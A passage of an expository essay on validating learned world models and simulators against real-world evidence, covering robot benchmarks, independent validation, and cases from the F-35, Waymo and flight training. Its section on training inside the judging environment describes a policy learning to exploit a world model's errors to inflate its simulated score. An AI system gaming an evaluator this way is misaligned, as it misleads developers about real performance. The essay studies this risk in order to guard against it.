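In the clearest example, a robot adjusts a bottle. Turning the bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut the success rate of the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change. A2World and GE-Sim 2.0 predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. With ten runs at each angle, that is a difference of two successes, which chance could easily produce.

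An average over the two angles would hide the problem. In the reference results, the policy always succeeds at −60 degrees and never at −80 degrees, which averages to 50%. A world model that gave success rates of 60% at −60 degrees and 40% at −80 degrees would have the same average. The developer would think the policy was mediocre at both angles and miss that a factory could use it safely by keeping every bottle at −60 degrees.

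Across the 60 pairs and seven world models, 400 of the 420 comparisons understated the change in success, but this count makes the bias look somewhat more consistent than it is. The comparisons aren't independent, because all seven models used the same pairs. The researchers also chose pairs with large changes, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The size of the errors is stronger evidence. For each kind of change, the models' predicted changes in success were off by 46 to 72 points on average, while the repeated simulator was off by at most 2.

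A good result for one kind of change is also weak evidence about the others. Ctrl-World correctly identified the harder scene in 76% of pairs when an object changed size, but in only 36% when the object was rotated. GE-Sim 2.0 did better on rotation than on size. DW05, which had the best success-rate correlation, had the worst result for size. A team that validated one of these models by resizing objects would have no good reason to trust it when objects are rotated.

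All these boundary tests used a simulator as the reference, including another 60 pairs in LIBERO, a simulator of a one-armed robot. The world models failed to reproduce the simulators' boundaries, but a real robot's boundaries may lie elsewhere and be less abrupt, because its movements and camera images vary more from run to run.

### Results on a real humanoid

*WorldFailBench* also includes 400 attempts by a physical G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Four versions of one policy tried to sweep rubbish into a dustpan, and four versions of another tried to put clothes in a basket. Their real success rates ranged from 28% to 78%. The researchers compared these attempts with six of the world models, leaving out BWM.

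The models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by an average of 9 to 24 percentage points, less than in RoboTwin. But nobody repeated the real trials to measure the effect of chance. If a type of failure occurs in 20% to 30% of attempts, two independent sets of 50 attempts will typically differ by 6 to 7 points. The two best models, GE-Sim 2.0 and A2World, had errors of about 9 points, so they may have done nearly as well as the number of trials allowed.

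The models did less well at identifying the stage and type of failures. For A2World, the correlation for failure stages was 0.467 for sweeping but 0.055 for clothes. For failure types, it was 0.512 for sweeping and −0.209 for clothes. With only four policy versions per task, these large differences could be due to chance. The real-robot results are therefore consistent with the simulated ones, but they are much weaker evidence and include no boundary test.

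### Errors that favour one outcome

Adding runs doesn't reduce a systematic error, which can also change size when the policy changes.

Some world models predict success too often because their training data contains few failures. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical error, in which the gripper misses an object and the object rises with it anyway. The researchers tested for such errors by changing where the gripper ended up in recorded robot movements. They made 160 altered movements across 54 tasks, and three people inspected each generated video for implausible events.

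Before a final round of training, their own model produced implausible interactions between robot and object in 48% of these videos, even though it had matched the recorded videos of the original movements more closely than any of the four other world models they tested. Its good results on recorded movements didn't extend to unrecorded ones, which is another example of the action-coverage gap. The 48% covers every kind of implausible interaction, so it isn't the share of failures that the model turned into successes.

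Other world models are too pessimistic. In one LIBERO task, a robot has to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Depending on the policy, 18% to 36% of attempts in the simulator failed at grasping the soup, compared with 98% to 100% in the world model DreamDojo. Developers therefore can't assume that every world model overestimates success rates and subtract a few points to correct for it.

The comparison model in *PrimeSim* shows why a correction may not last. It underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. Its error averaged 8.3 points over all eight, so it must have averaged about 4.7 on the other five. A developer who had validated the model only on those five would have expected errors of about 5 points, then found errors two to four times as large on the next, better policies.

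The ranking was also less accurate. In the reference simulator, the top three policies succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time. In the comparison model, they scored about 67%, 69% and 67%, with the best policy slightly below the other two. Each policy ran from only 300 starting states, so the order of the comparison model's scores could be chance, but the model clearly did not reproduce the 6-point difference between the best and third-best policies. Developers try to improve on the policies they have already tested, so errors that grow with a policy's ability are likely to affect the choices that matter most to them.

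### A cheaper setting that reversed a ranking

Agreement can break down even when the policy stays the same. Many video world models start each image as random noise and clean it up in a series of sampling steps. Using fewer steps reduces the computation the simulation needs. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* compared three policies' success in five world models against published real-world results, first with ten sampling steps and then with two.

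Three of the models made their predictions from images compressed by a program trained only to reconstruct the originals. With two steps, all three ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. Their correlations with real success, calculated over all policy-task pairs, fell from 0.49–0.57 to 0.15–0.21. The models' weights, the policies and the tasks did not change.

A check on a single policy would probably have missed the problem, because within each policy the correlation between simulated and real success across the 17 tasks changed by at most 0.14. The models' results still distinguished easy tasks from hard ones about as well as before, but they no longer showed the difference between the policies.

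The other two models used image compression that the researchers had also trained to capture how a scene changes over time. With two steps, these models kept the real order of the policies, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The researchers later trained three of the five models for twice as long. The one without the extra training objective improved to 0.61 with ten steps but still fell to 0.20 with two, so longer training alone didn't solve the problem.

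Both rounds tested only one trained copy of each model, and another copy might behave differently. The experiment also doesn't show whether the poorer images misled the policies, the automated judge or both. Whichever it was, a validation result applies to the whole set-up, including the sampling setting. A team that validates with ten sampling steps and then uses two to save money no longer has evidence for its rankings.

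### Training a policy in the environment that judges it

The risk is greater when developers use the same world model to train a policy and then to measure its success. Training rewards whatever raises the simulated score. If $s$ is the real success rate and $e$ is the amount by which the world model overstates it, the simulated score is

$$\hat{s} = s + e$$

and a policy can raise its score by increasing either term. The training process has no way to tell them apart, so it favours behaviour that the world model wrongly shows as successful.

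Suppose a robot can pick up a mug with a firm grip or a careless one. The firm grip works 70% of the time, both in reality and in the world model. The careless grip works 20% of the time in reality, but in the world model the mug often rises with the gripper when it shouldn't, so that grip appears to work 90% of the time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the careless grip | 2% | 90% |
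| Success in the world model | 70.4% | 88% |
| Success in reality | 69% | 25% |
| Overstatement | 1.4 points | 63 points |

Validating the world model before training would show almost perfect agreement, because the original policy rarely uses the careless grip. During training, the policy tries both grips and uses the careless one more and more because it earns more reward. The world model hasn't changed, but the policy now mostly uses the grip that the model gets wrong. More simulated runs would still give about 88%, because they rely on the same world model.

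Training is riskier than choosing among finished checkpoints, because it can create new behaviour and push that behaviour further over many rounds.

Yin and colleagues saw such exploitation on a real robot when they trained a policy inside a world model that had learned only from human demonstrations. But training inside PlayWorld improved success on the real robot.

*PrimeSim* reports a more reassuring result, though its reference is a simulator, LIBERO. The researchers trained a policy for 200 rounds entirely inside their world model and used LIBERO only to measure the policy before and after training. In each round, the training method compared groups of eight attempts, which an image classifier had labeled as successes or failures, and reinforced the more successful ones.

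| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in PrimeSim | 60.1% | 71.9% | +11.8 points |
| Success in LIBERO | 61.7% | 73.2% | +11.5 points |

The policy's score gains in PrimeSim and in LIBERO, the reference simulator, differed by 0.3 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the improvement therefore carried over to LIBERO. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit errors in PrimeSim, its score would have risen much more there than in LIBERO.

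The researchers deliberately kept training short and compared the success rates at only two points in time. A policy may first learn what really works and start exploiting errors later, when genuine improvements become harder to find. Detecting this would require measuring both success rates regularly during a much longer run to see whether the simulated rate keeps rising after the reference rate levels off. The two experiments also used different robots, data and references, so they don't show which precaution would keep a longer run safe.

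### When a change calls for new validation

Whether a team needs new real trials depends on what has changed. If only the world model, its sampling setting or the judge has changed, the old real results are still correct. After every update, the team can rerun the same policies in simulation and compare the outcomes with those real results, without using the robot. But it will need new real trials if it has tuned the world model to match the old ones.

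A new policy needs real trials because nobody knows yet how it behaves on the robot. For a minor update, a small paired sample may be enough to confirm that the world model's error hasn't grown. A larger sample makes sense if the policy scores higher than any the team has validated, fails in new ways, or was trained inside the world model.

The most accurate world model can differ even between closely related policies. *WorldFailBench* tested three versions of one policy in LIBERO, each trained on a different amount of data. Ctrl-World gave the most accurate estimates of how often each type of failure occurred for the versions trained on all or half of the data, but A2World was the most accurate for the version trained on 20%.

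Changes to the scene can matter as much as changes to the policy. *PrimeSim* tested its model on recordings of a familiar two-armed robot with unfamiliar clothes, surroundings and camera positions. The generated arms still followed their commands, but the generated cloth drifted away from what the commands should have produced once the contact became complicated. A test of arm movement alone would have missed this error in simulating clothes folding. Another 200 training steps on the new recordings removed most of the error.

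A different robot requires a full validation, since the old trials were run on another machine. The same researchers adapted their model to two robot arms and a handheld gripper that were new to it, using 100 to 200 training steps for each. They counted this as a success when the generated machine followed its commands and the scene responded to the motion. This suggests that a world model can be adapted with little training, but they did not check whether policies would succeed as often in the adapted model as on the new robots.

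| Change | Evidence that remains useful | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| World model, sampling steps or judge | Stored real trials | New simulated runs of the same policies |
| Minor policy update | Earlier error measurements, as a guide | A small paired sample |
| Much stronger policy, or one trained in the world model | Little beyond the test procedure | A larger paired sample, including a study of failures |
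| New objects, cameras or surroundings | Results for the old setting only | Paired trials in the new setting |
| New robot | The test procedure | A full validation |

A team can skip many of the checks on such a list if it will test the top few candidates on a robot anyway, but not if it wants to report a success rate without further trials.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Developers of world models can reply that these are faults of current models and are shrinking quickly. Some of the best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who collected human judgements of defects in 44,900 generated videos and used them to train an automated judge. They then used the judge's scores to train their world model on altered movements. The share of test videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% (77 videos) to 6% (10 videos), without any new recordings of real robots.

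With this method, a world model could learn to produce defects that the judge misses. Li and colleagues guarded against this by having people assess the final videos. However, they created the test movements in the same way as the altered movements used in training, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of unusual movement.

A plausible video can also show the wrong outcome. For example, a video of a gripper holding a wet mug firmly may have no visible defect, even though the real gripper would drop it. GE-Sim 2.0 produced implausible interactions in only 7.5% of the videos that Li and colleagues tested, almost as few as their final model. In *WorldFailBench*, however, its correlation for failure stages was about zero. The two tests used different robots and training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model that produces few visible defects can still get failures wrong.

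PrimeSim's results support the developers' reply more directly, because they concern success rates. Its error over the eight policies averaged 2.8 points and was at most 7.0, while the comparison model's averaged 8.3. PrimeSim also ranked all eight policies correctly. But neither PrimeSim nor DreamTrue was among the seven models in *WorldFailBench*, so it isn't known whether they would reproduce the bottle's failure at −80 degrees.

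A convincing test would use conditions that the developers could not have prepared for. The developers would freeze the world model and all its settings, then publish its predicted success rates for new policies and for pairs of slightly different scenes. Some policies should be stronger than any in the earlier validation, and some should have trained inside the world model. An outside laboratory would then test the same policies in the same scenes on a real robot, twice, and the difference between the two sets of runs would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

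Sixty pairs of scenes with ten runs in each scene would take 1,200 real runs, or 48 hours at 2.4 minutes each, and the repeat would double that. Finding the pairs would take more time, although the laboratory could look for candidates in a physics-based simulator first. The laboratory would need new pairs for each generation of world models, because developers would soon train on the old ones.

Better models would solve the problem if their errors on new policies and scenes fell towards the level found in repeated real trials. If the errors fell only for policies and scenes that developers had already checked, each new condition would still need its own real trials.

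## Who should validate the environment, and against what

A developer that validates its own world model chooses the policies, the scenes, the measure of agreement and when to stop testing. Even an honest developer tends to make choices that favour its product, and readers can't see the alternatives it dropped. Outside validators solve only part of this problem if they use the developer's recordings or compare one simulator with another.

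### Independent people, data and reference environments

Independent people should set the tolerance, run the real trials and score the outcomes. Suppose a robot sets a cup down half on its coaster. An employee who knows that the simulation predicted success may count this as a success. If 10 of 100 attempts are similarly borderline, generous scoring can raise the measured real-world success rate by 10 points. Blind scoring removes much of this problem, even inside a company. 1X used a form of blinding when it hid from its operators which policy was running.

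Independent data come from policies and conditions that the developer neither chose nor trained on. Even an honest outside auditor who reruns the developer's test set will get the developer's result. If that set contains only dry mugs, the audit can confirm that the world model is accurate only for dry mugs. The safest data are recordings the auditor makes after the developer has frozen the model, because the model can't have learned from them.

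A reference environment is independent if it doesn't share the errors of the environment under test. Physical trials meet this condition. A second simulator may not, because both programs can leave out the same hazard. The developer may also have trained the world model on the second simulator's footage, as Yang and colleagues did with CARLA.

A validation can be independent in one of these respects and not in the others:

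| Validation | Who carries it out | Who chooses the policies and scenes | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models compared with RoboArena | The developers | The developers, from existing records | Real robot arms |
| PrimeSim | The developers | The developers | LIBERO, a simulator |
| Virtual confirmatory test, as the European Commission proposes | An outside assessor | The assessor | None beyond the manufacturer's own toolchain |

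### Why a second simulator leaves the real gap unmeasured

Let $s$ be a policy's real success rate, $a$ its rate in an established simulator and $w$ its rate in a new world model. The world model's error is

$$w-s=(w-a)+(a-s)$$

Comparing the world model with the simulator measures only $w-a$, the difference between their success rates. Suppose the world model's rate is 3 points higher. If the simulator overstates real success by 12 points, the world model overstates it by 15, but if the simulator understates it by 3, the world model is exactly right. The comparison gives the same result in both cases.

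A high correlation doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next either. If the world model has a correlation of $r_1$ with the simulator, and the simulator has a correlation of $r_2$ with reality, the world model's correlation with reality can be as low as

$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If a simulator's correlation with a benchmark is 0.9, and the benchmark's correlation with real-world results is also 0.9, the simulator's correlation with real-world results could be as low as 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, it could be as low as −0.02, so a positive correlation isn't guaranteed. PrimeSim's correlation with LIBERO was 0.99. If LIBERO's correlation with a real kitchen were 0.8, PrimeSim's could be as low as 0.71.

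A second simulator is still useful. It can repeat a scene exactly, stage a crash and complete thousands of runs overnight. If two simulators built in different ways disagree, at least one is wrong, and the tester knows where to run real-world trials. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may fail to reproduce, for example, the low sun that blinds a real camera.

### Recording predictions before the trials

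A sound validation starts with a written statement of the environment's intended use and the largest error that use can tolerate. The developer then freezes the environment and its settings, and deposits the environment's predictions with someone else before the real trials begin. To keep the predictions from the robot's operators, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of them. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single digit.

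Depositing predictions before the real results are known matters because a developer who has seen the results can retrain the model until the numbers match, report whichever measure of agreement looks best, or drop a task that "didn't work". A developer can do any of this in good faith. Suppose a world model is too inaccurate for its purpose but has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. A developer who tries ten such versions and reports the best has about a 65% chance of a pass, if the versions pass or fail independently. Depositing a single prediction in advance keeps the chance at 10%.

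The validator should draw some conditions at random from the declared range to estimate the average error. It should choose others where it suspects the environment is inaccurate, and report those results separately. It also needs to test policies from other companies, because a developer's own policies may behave in ways that its world model was trained on.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a hotel wants a robot arm that puts mugs on shelves, and can tolerate a simulator that overstates the arm's success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The developer files six predicted success rates, and an outside laboratory then runs 400 real attempts to test each one.

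| Condition | Predicted success | Real success | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic mugs | 94% | 91% | 3 points |
| Wet mugs | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Glass mugs | 88% | 62% | 26 points |
| Dim light | 85% | 81% | 4 points |
| Crowded shelf | 76% | 80% | −4 points |
| Another company's policy | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

With 400 attempts per condition, chance would rarely move a real rate by more than 5 points, so five of the predictions are good enough for the hotel and the one for glass mugs is not. If the developer left that row out, it could report an average overstatement of 2.2 points. Even with the row, the average is 6.2 points, within the hotel's limit. The hotel therefore needs to see every prediction. It could then use the simulator for everything except glass, or ask for real trials with glass mugs.

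The laboratory would need 96 hours for these 2,400 attempts at 2.4 minutes each.

### RoboArena as an outside reference

Few laboratories can afford such a test alone, but they could share the work. RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, already collects real trials of general-purpose robot policies from different sites. A world-model developer who uses its records doesn't run the robots or decide how well they did.

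So far, developers have used those records only in hindsight. Chen and colleagues generated all their rollouts from past sessions, and Tu and colleagues picked the six policies for their test from RoboArena's leaderboard. The real outcomes existed before the simulated ones, so nothing in the procedure would have stopped a developer from adjusting its model until the two agreed. Tu and colleagues had also trained their model on about 45,000 recordings of Franka arms, the make used in Chen and colleagues' RoboArena sessions, so they probably tested it on a make of robot it had been trained on.

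The same network could test world models' predictions before the real results are released. For each new policy, every laboratory would photograph the starting scene and share the picture but keep the outcome secret. World-model developers would run the policy from that picture and submit their predictions, and the laboratory would then release the real result. A test the size of Tu and colleagues', with six new policies in 90 sessions each, would take 540 real runs, or about 22 hours of work in total across the laboratories.

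RoboArena would be a poor reference for many other uses. Tests of an arm at a table can't show how a robot behaves around people, and the tasks that laboratories choose aren't a random sample of the work in any particular warehouse.

### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The validation of the American F-35 fighter's simulator shows what a large, high-stakes validation against physical data involves. The simulator, called the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), is conventionally engineered rather than learned. Pilots sit in mock cockpits and fly "F-35 In-A-Box", a digital model of the aircraft supplied by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

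#### Why the Pentagon needed it

Open-air test ranges can't reproduce a modern air war. In *Joint Simulation Environment*, a presentation for the US Navy's aircraft command, Smith (2018) says that a significant percentage of the planned test points could not be carried out on these ranges. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in its fiscal 2020 report that, apart from actual combat against a comparably armed enemy, the simulator was the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately.

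The test plan called for 64 trials in the simulator, which was 42% of all required missions, according to DOT&E. Pilots would defend against enemy aircraft in 11 trials and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 would combine attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

#### The flight data

DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the annual report for fiscal 2021, describes validating the simulator by comparing both its separate components and the whole system with F-35 flight-test data. The flights used specially instrumented aircraft, and emitters on the ground imitated modern air-defence radars. The Georgia Tech Research Institute helped compare the simulated and real behaviour of individual systems and of sensor fusion, the software that combines data from different sensors. DOT&E warned that without such flight-test data the simulator might misrepresent the aircraft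 and mislead the forces, Congress and the officials deciding on production.

These data could not show how the aircraft would perform in the dense battles the Pentagon needed the simulator for, because no range could stage them. The validators could check the parts and the smaller missions, but they had to extrapolate to the battles.

#### Why it took years

In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved the work from Lockheed Martin to a government team, which expected to finish in 2017. DOT&E says the team underestimated the effort of joining so many software models, and that the schedule slipped by almost a year every year. In 2020 the pandemic kept specialists from travelling while they were trying to fix problems in how the models interacted. Three research institutions, including GTRI, reviewed the project in 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and staff.

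Meanwhile, the testers finished their real flights over Nevada in September 2019, as DOT&E recorded, and their last missile trial in June 2021. They then waited more than two years for the simulator. In October 2022 the accrediting authority rated 74% of the validation files for individual components as likely to pass, and the team was still checking that the models worked correctly together.

According to the Air Force's own test centre, AFOTEC, the operational test team proposed a new approach in late 2022, in which its members joined the validation team and took over management of the simulator programme. AFOTEC credits this change with speeding up accreditation. The change also made the validators less independent, because the people who needed the simulator for their test were now helping to decide whether it was accurate enough. DOT&E, which had to approve the test, stayed outside the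 team.

#### What the officials decided

On 1 September 2023 the programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations". DOT&E reports that the simulator still fell short of its requirements in 65 ways, some of them in its models of the F-35, the battlefield and the enemy's weapons. The office reviewed the measures meant to compensate for these deficiencies, judged that the testing would be adequate and let it go ahead. The pilots flew all 64 trials that month. By then, Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 F-35s (Breaking Defense, 2023).

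DOT&E published a classified report on the whole test in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March.

This validation had a physical reference, a stated use and an outside office that could refuse approval, but it lacked public results. DOT&E's open reports give the number of deficiencies but not how far the simulated results were from the flights. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had already complained in *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021* that most of the important details appeared only in the non-public version of that year's report. Secrecy about a fighter's weaknesses is easy to justify, but it prevents outside researchers from learning from the simulation's errors. The timing also weakened the check. A refusal in 2023 could have delayed full-rate production, but more than 900 aircraft had already been built.

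The accreditation didn't carry over to new software. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, in the fiscal 2025 report, expects the next version to be accredited early in fiscal 2027, more than three years after the first. The programme office planned to deliver that version earlier, without the validation that operational tests require. DOT&E had described the aim as a version usable for training.

### Waymo's world model and the 2026 recalls

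Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced a learned environment for its cars on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). The environment, called the Waymo World Model, adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera images and data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, the other traffic and the weather.

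Waymo showed simulated scenes that its cars would almost never meet, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It said that simulating such events creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark". The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The scenes show that the model can generate a flood, but not that a car would behave in it as it would in a real one.

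Waymo could check some of this with data it already has. If its cars record camera images and lidar together, it could give the model the images from a new drive, have it generate the lidar data, and compare the output with the real measurements. Checking other uses requires new trials. For example, Waymo says engineers can use the model to take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and ask whether it could safely have driven more confidently.

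#### The recalls

Waymo recalled cars twice in the following months, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese opinion column. In May it recalled about 3,800 because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road. In late June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on high-speed roads and keep driving fast. Those cars either failed to recognise the closure or wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard.

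The column argues that real traffic keeps combining familiar things, such as cones, speed and temporary signs, in ways that no training set fully covers. It therefore cautions against reading these events simply as a defect in the world model. It doesn't say that Waymo used the model to approve the software in the recalled cars.

Recalls could still be useful to a validator, because they are known failures that nobody selected to make a simulator look good. The validator could run the recalled software in a simulator that had never used data from those incidents. A good simulator should show some of the cars entering the closed lane for the same reason the real cars did. DoNews distinguishes a perception problem, where the car misses the closure, from a planning problem, where it sees the closure but ranks another danger higher. The validator would then run the repaired software in the simulator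 and confirm the results for both versions on a track with real cones.

The test should also include roads unrelated to the fault. DoNews describes research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and colleagues at the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training makes a driving system safer in some situations and less safe in others.

### The developers' case against outside validators

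Developers can object that outsiders lack the data and expertise to judge a complex simulator. The F-35 simulator partly supports this objection, because after a government team took over from the manufacturer, a job planned for two years took eight. Outsiders can also run a fair test incorrectly. If a laboratory enters the wrong camera height, a good world model will fail, and the laboratory may blame the model.

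Outsiders would also have trouble finding suitable data to test against. Waymo says its model generates lidar data unique to its own hardware, so a laboratory with different sensors couldn't check that data. It also says Genie 3 was trained on an "extremely large and diverse set of videos". An outsider who finds old footage of an unusual accident has no easy way to tell whether it was in the training data.

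Checking a prediction takes much less expertise than building the simulator that made it. An outside validator needs a real machine, a set of test conditions and a way to score the results, but not the model's code or training data. The developer can run the simulation on its own computers, using scenes that the validator reveals only after the model is frozen. If the scenes are also recorded after the freeze, the model can't have trained on them. The developer can check the set-up of each scene before anyone sees the outcome, to prevent mistakes such as a wrong camera height.

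Some validations need inside knowledge, especially when the validator wants to know why a prediction failed. The F-35 programme met this need by putting testers and developers on one team while a separate office decided whether the result was adequate. A regulator could divide the work the same way, letting the company's engineers help run the comparison but giving them no vote on the conditions, the tolerance or the decision.

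A customer or regulator should settle its right to test a simulator before it starts to depend on the results, because access is easiest to secure early. Defense Daily reports that Lockheed Martin claimed to have developed nine pieces of simulation software entirely at its own expense, and that the government had to accept a special licence restricting how it could use, modify or disclose them. DOT&E later listed licensing problems with the aircraft model among the causes of delay in updating the simulator.

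If the developer hires the validator and can replace it after a bad result, the validator has a reason to be lenient. An authority could instead assign the validator and charge the developer a fixed fee, or carry out the physical tests itself, as European approval authorities already may. This expense makes little sense for a team choosing among its own checkpoints, but it is easier to justify for a driverless car, because the people a mistake could harm had no part in choosing the tests.

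## Past cases in which simulation stood in for physical evidence

Governments have accepted simulation in place of some animal tests, some tests in empty airliners and some underground nuclear tests in Nevada. But before two fatal accidents, people had relied on simulations in conditions where nobody had compared them with reality. None of these simulators was a learned environment. Engineers wrote them from known science, fitted them to measurements, or did both.

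### Virtual patients instead of laboratory animals

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, a hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas gives it automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Too high a dose can make the patient's glucose fall dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), so developers used to test these programs on animals before people.

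In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova (UVA/Padova) as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-pump control programs. *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, by the simulator's developers, Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), describes a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, along with models of the sensor's errors and the pump's delays. The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They share the same equations but differ in parameters such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The test is closed-loop because each dose changes the glucose readings that the control program receives next.

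Kovatchev and colleagues found that the simulator reproduced how widely real patients differ in their response to insulin, the glucose levels of children in clinical trials, and the course of moderate hypoglycaemia that researchers had induced in adults. They also compared simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors in 28 patients. The difference was not statistically significant, which is weak evidence of agreement for the reasons Robinson and Froese give. The error frequencies are more convincing. When the team sorted the errors into eight size ranges, the simulated and real shares in each range differed by at most 3.2 percentage points.

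The animal trials were only a rough guide to how people would respond. The developers argue that a large virtual population represents the differences between patients better than a small group of animals. They could also simulate accidents that no one could ethically stage. In one simulation, a faulty pump empties its whole reservoir at full speed, and the glucose level of a virtual patient who is very sensitive to insulin falls from 110 to 70 milligrams per decilitre, the bottom of the target range, in 37.5 minutes.

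The FDA accepted simulation only for the step before human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues describe it as "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". On 17 April 2008, according to the developer Cobelli (2022), the FDA approved a human trial of an artificial pancreas based entirely on simulated tests. According to UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of type 1 diabetes*, simulation cut several years of development to six months. By late October, five patients had tried the system in Virginia, the University of Virginia (2008) announced.

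#### What the human trials revealed

Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that real patients in later closed-loop trials had hypoglycaemia, the most dangerous outcome, much more often than the simulator's virtual patients did. The earlier comparison had not revealed this. A simulator can reproduce an episode that researchers induce but still produce spontaneous episodes at the wrong rate.

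Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe the repair. In people, the effect of insulin grows stronger once glucose falls below a certain level, and the 2008 equations left this out. The developers added it to the equation for how fast the body's tissues take up glucose:

$$U = \frac{\big[V_0 + V_x X\,(1+r_1 R)\big]\,G}{K+G}$$

Here $U$ is the rate of uptake, $G$ is the amount of glucose in the tissues and $X$ is the action of insulin, while $V_0$, $V_x$, $K$ and $r_1$ are constants for each patient. When glucose is at or above the patient's usual level, the new term $R$ is zero and the equation is the same as in 2008. As glucose falls below that level, $R$ rises, so the same insulin removes glucose faster. The new version also includes glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

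The virtual patients had another weakness. In 2008 the developers had no reliable data on how the model's parameters vary together in people with diabetes, so they used the variation in adults without diabetes and adjusted the averages. Dalla Man and colleagues report that 32 academic research groups used this version.

Researchers use the simulator to design control programs as well as to test them. A program tuned on the 2008 version could therefore have given real patients too much insulin, much as a robot policy can exploit a world model's errors. The required human trials revealed the problem before such programs went on general sale.

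The developers have since extended the simulator's validated range from one meal to a whole day (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018, *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*). The simulator doesn't model physical activity (*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*), so a good simulated result is weak evidence about a patient who exercises after lunch.

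### Flight simulators and the limits of flight-test data

Airlines used to do much of their pilot training in real aircraft without passengers. This was expensive, and practising engine failures near the ground sometimes caused crashes. Full flight simulators, which combine a working copy of the cockpit with a moving platform and a computer-generated view, now replace most of those flights. In a Level D simulator, the most advanced grade, an airline pilot can learn a new type of aircraft without flying it. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then carry passengers, with a specially qualified captain supervising.

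In the United States, Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations requires operators of flight simulators to compare them with flight-test data, which usually come from the aircraft's manufacturer. For each manoeuvre on a long list, the operator repeats the recorded flight in the simulator and checks that the results stay within a fixed tolerance. In a normal climb, for example, the airspeed has to be within 3 knots of the flight data, and the rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet per minute. Pilots also fly the simulator to judge whether it handles like the aircraft.

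The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluates each simulator before its first use and regularly afterwards. The operator must also repeat the measured tests every year, because worn controls or a software change could make a simulator less accurate after it has passed.

Fixed tolerances are easier to set for a flight simulator than for a simulator of a general-purpose robot. Airlines that fly the same aircraft need roughly the same things from its simulator, and the aircraft may change little over decades. Its manufacturer also has to fly many of the manoeuvres to get the aircraft certified, so much of the reference data already exists.

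The tolerances apply only to conditions that someone has flown and recorded. Test pilots don't roll airliners upside down to collect simulator data, so the simulator's response in such conditions depends on wind-tunnel results, calculation and extrapolation.

#### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 lost its tail fin shortly after taking off from New York, and 265 people died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer, American Airlines Flight 587* (2004), the aircraft flew into turbulence from another airliner's wake. The first officer, who was flying, responded by pushing the rudder pedals back and forth. This put about twice the certified limit load on the fin, which broke off.

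The airline had taught its pilots to recover from steep banks partly in a simulator, since practising this in an airliner would be dangerous. In the exercise, the software rolled the simulated aircraft steeply and at first suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls, which real wake turbulence doesn't do. Ordinary qualification tests would probably have missed the problem, because they compare the simulator with recorded manoeuvres and this roll was an artificial addition.

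The NTSB found that the simulator exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of the effects of wake turbulence and led him to associate it with aggressive recovery techniques. It could also have taught him to use the controls in ways that would produce a very different, confusing response in flight than in the simulator. The airline's classroom teaching had also encouraged pilots to use the rudder.

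These findings show only what the training could have done. The first officer already tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and the aircraft's rudder pedals were unusually light and sensitive. The board named both the rudder design and elements of the training programme as contributing factors. According to the NTSB's letter of recommendations, the staff's draft listed training first, but the final version put the rudder design first, over the objections of two members.

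The NTSB asked for FAA standards for this kind of training. It also suggested that simulators without motion, or simple computer screens, might teach pilots to recognise an upset (an unintended and extreme pitch or bank) with less risk of teaching them something false. A moving cockpit can make a simulator's untested response feel convincing, just as sharp video can make a wrong outcome look real.

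#### Later rules on stalls and upsets

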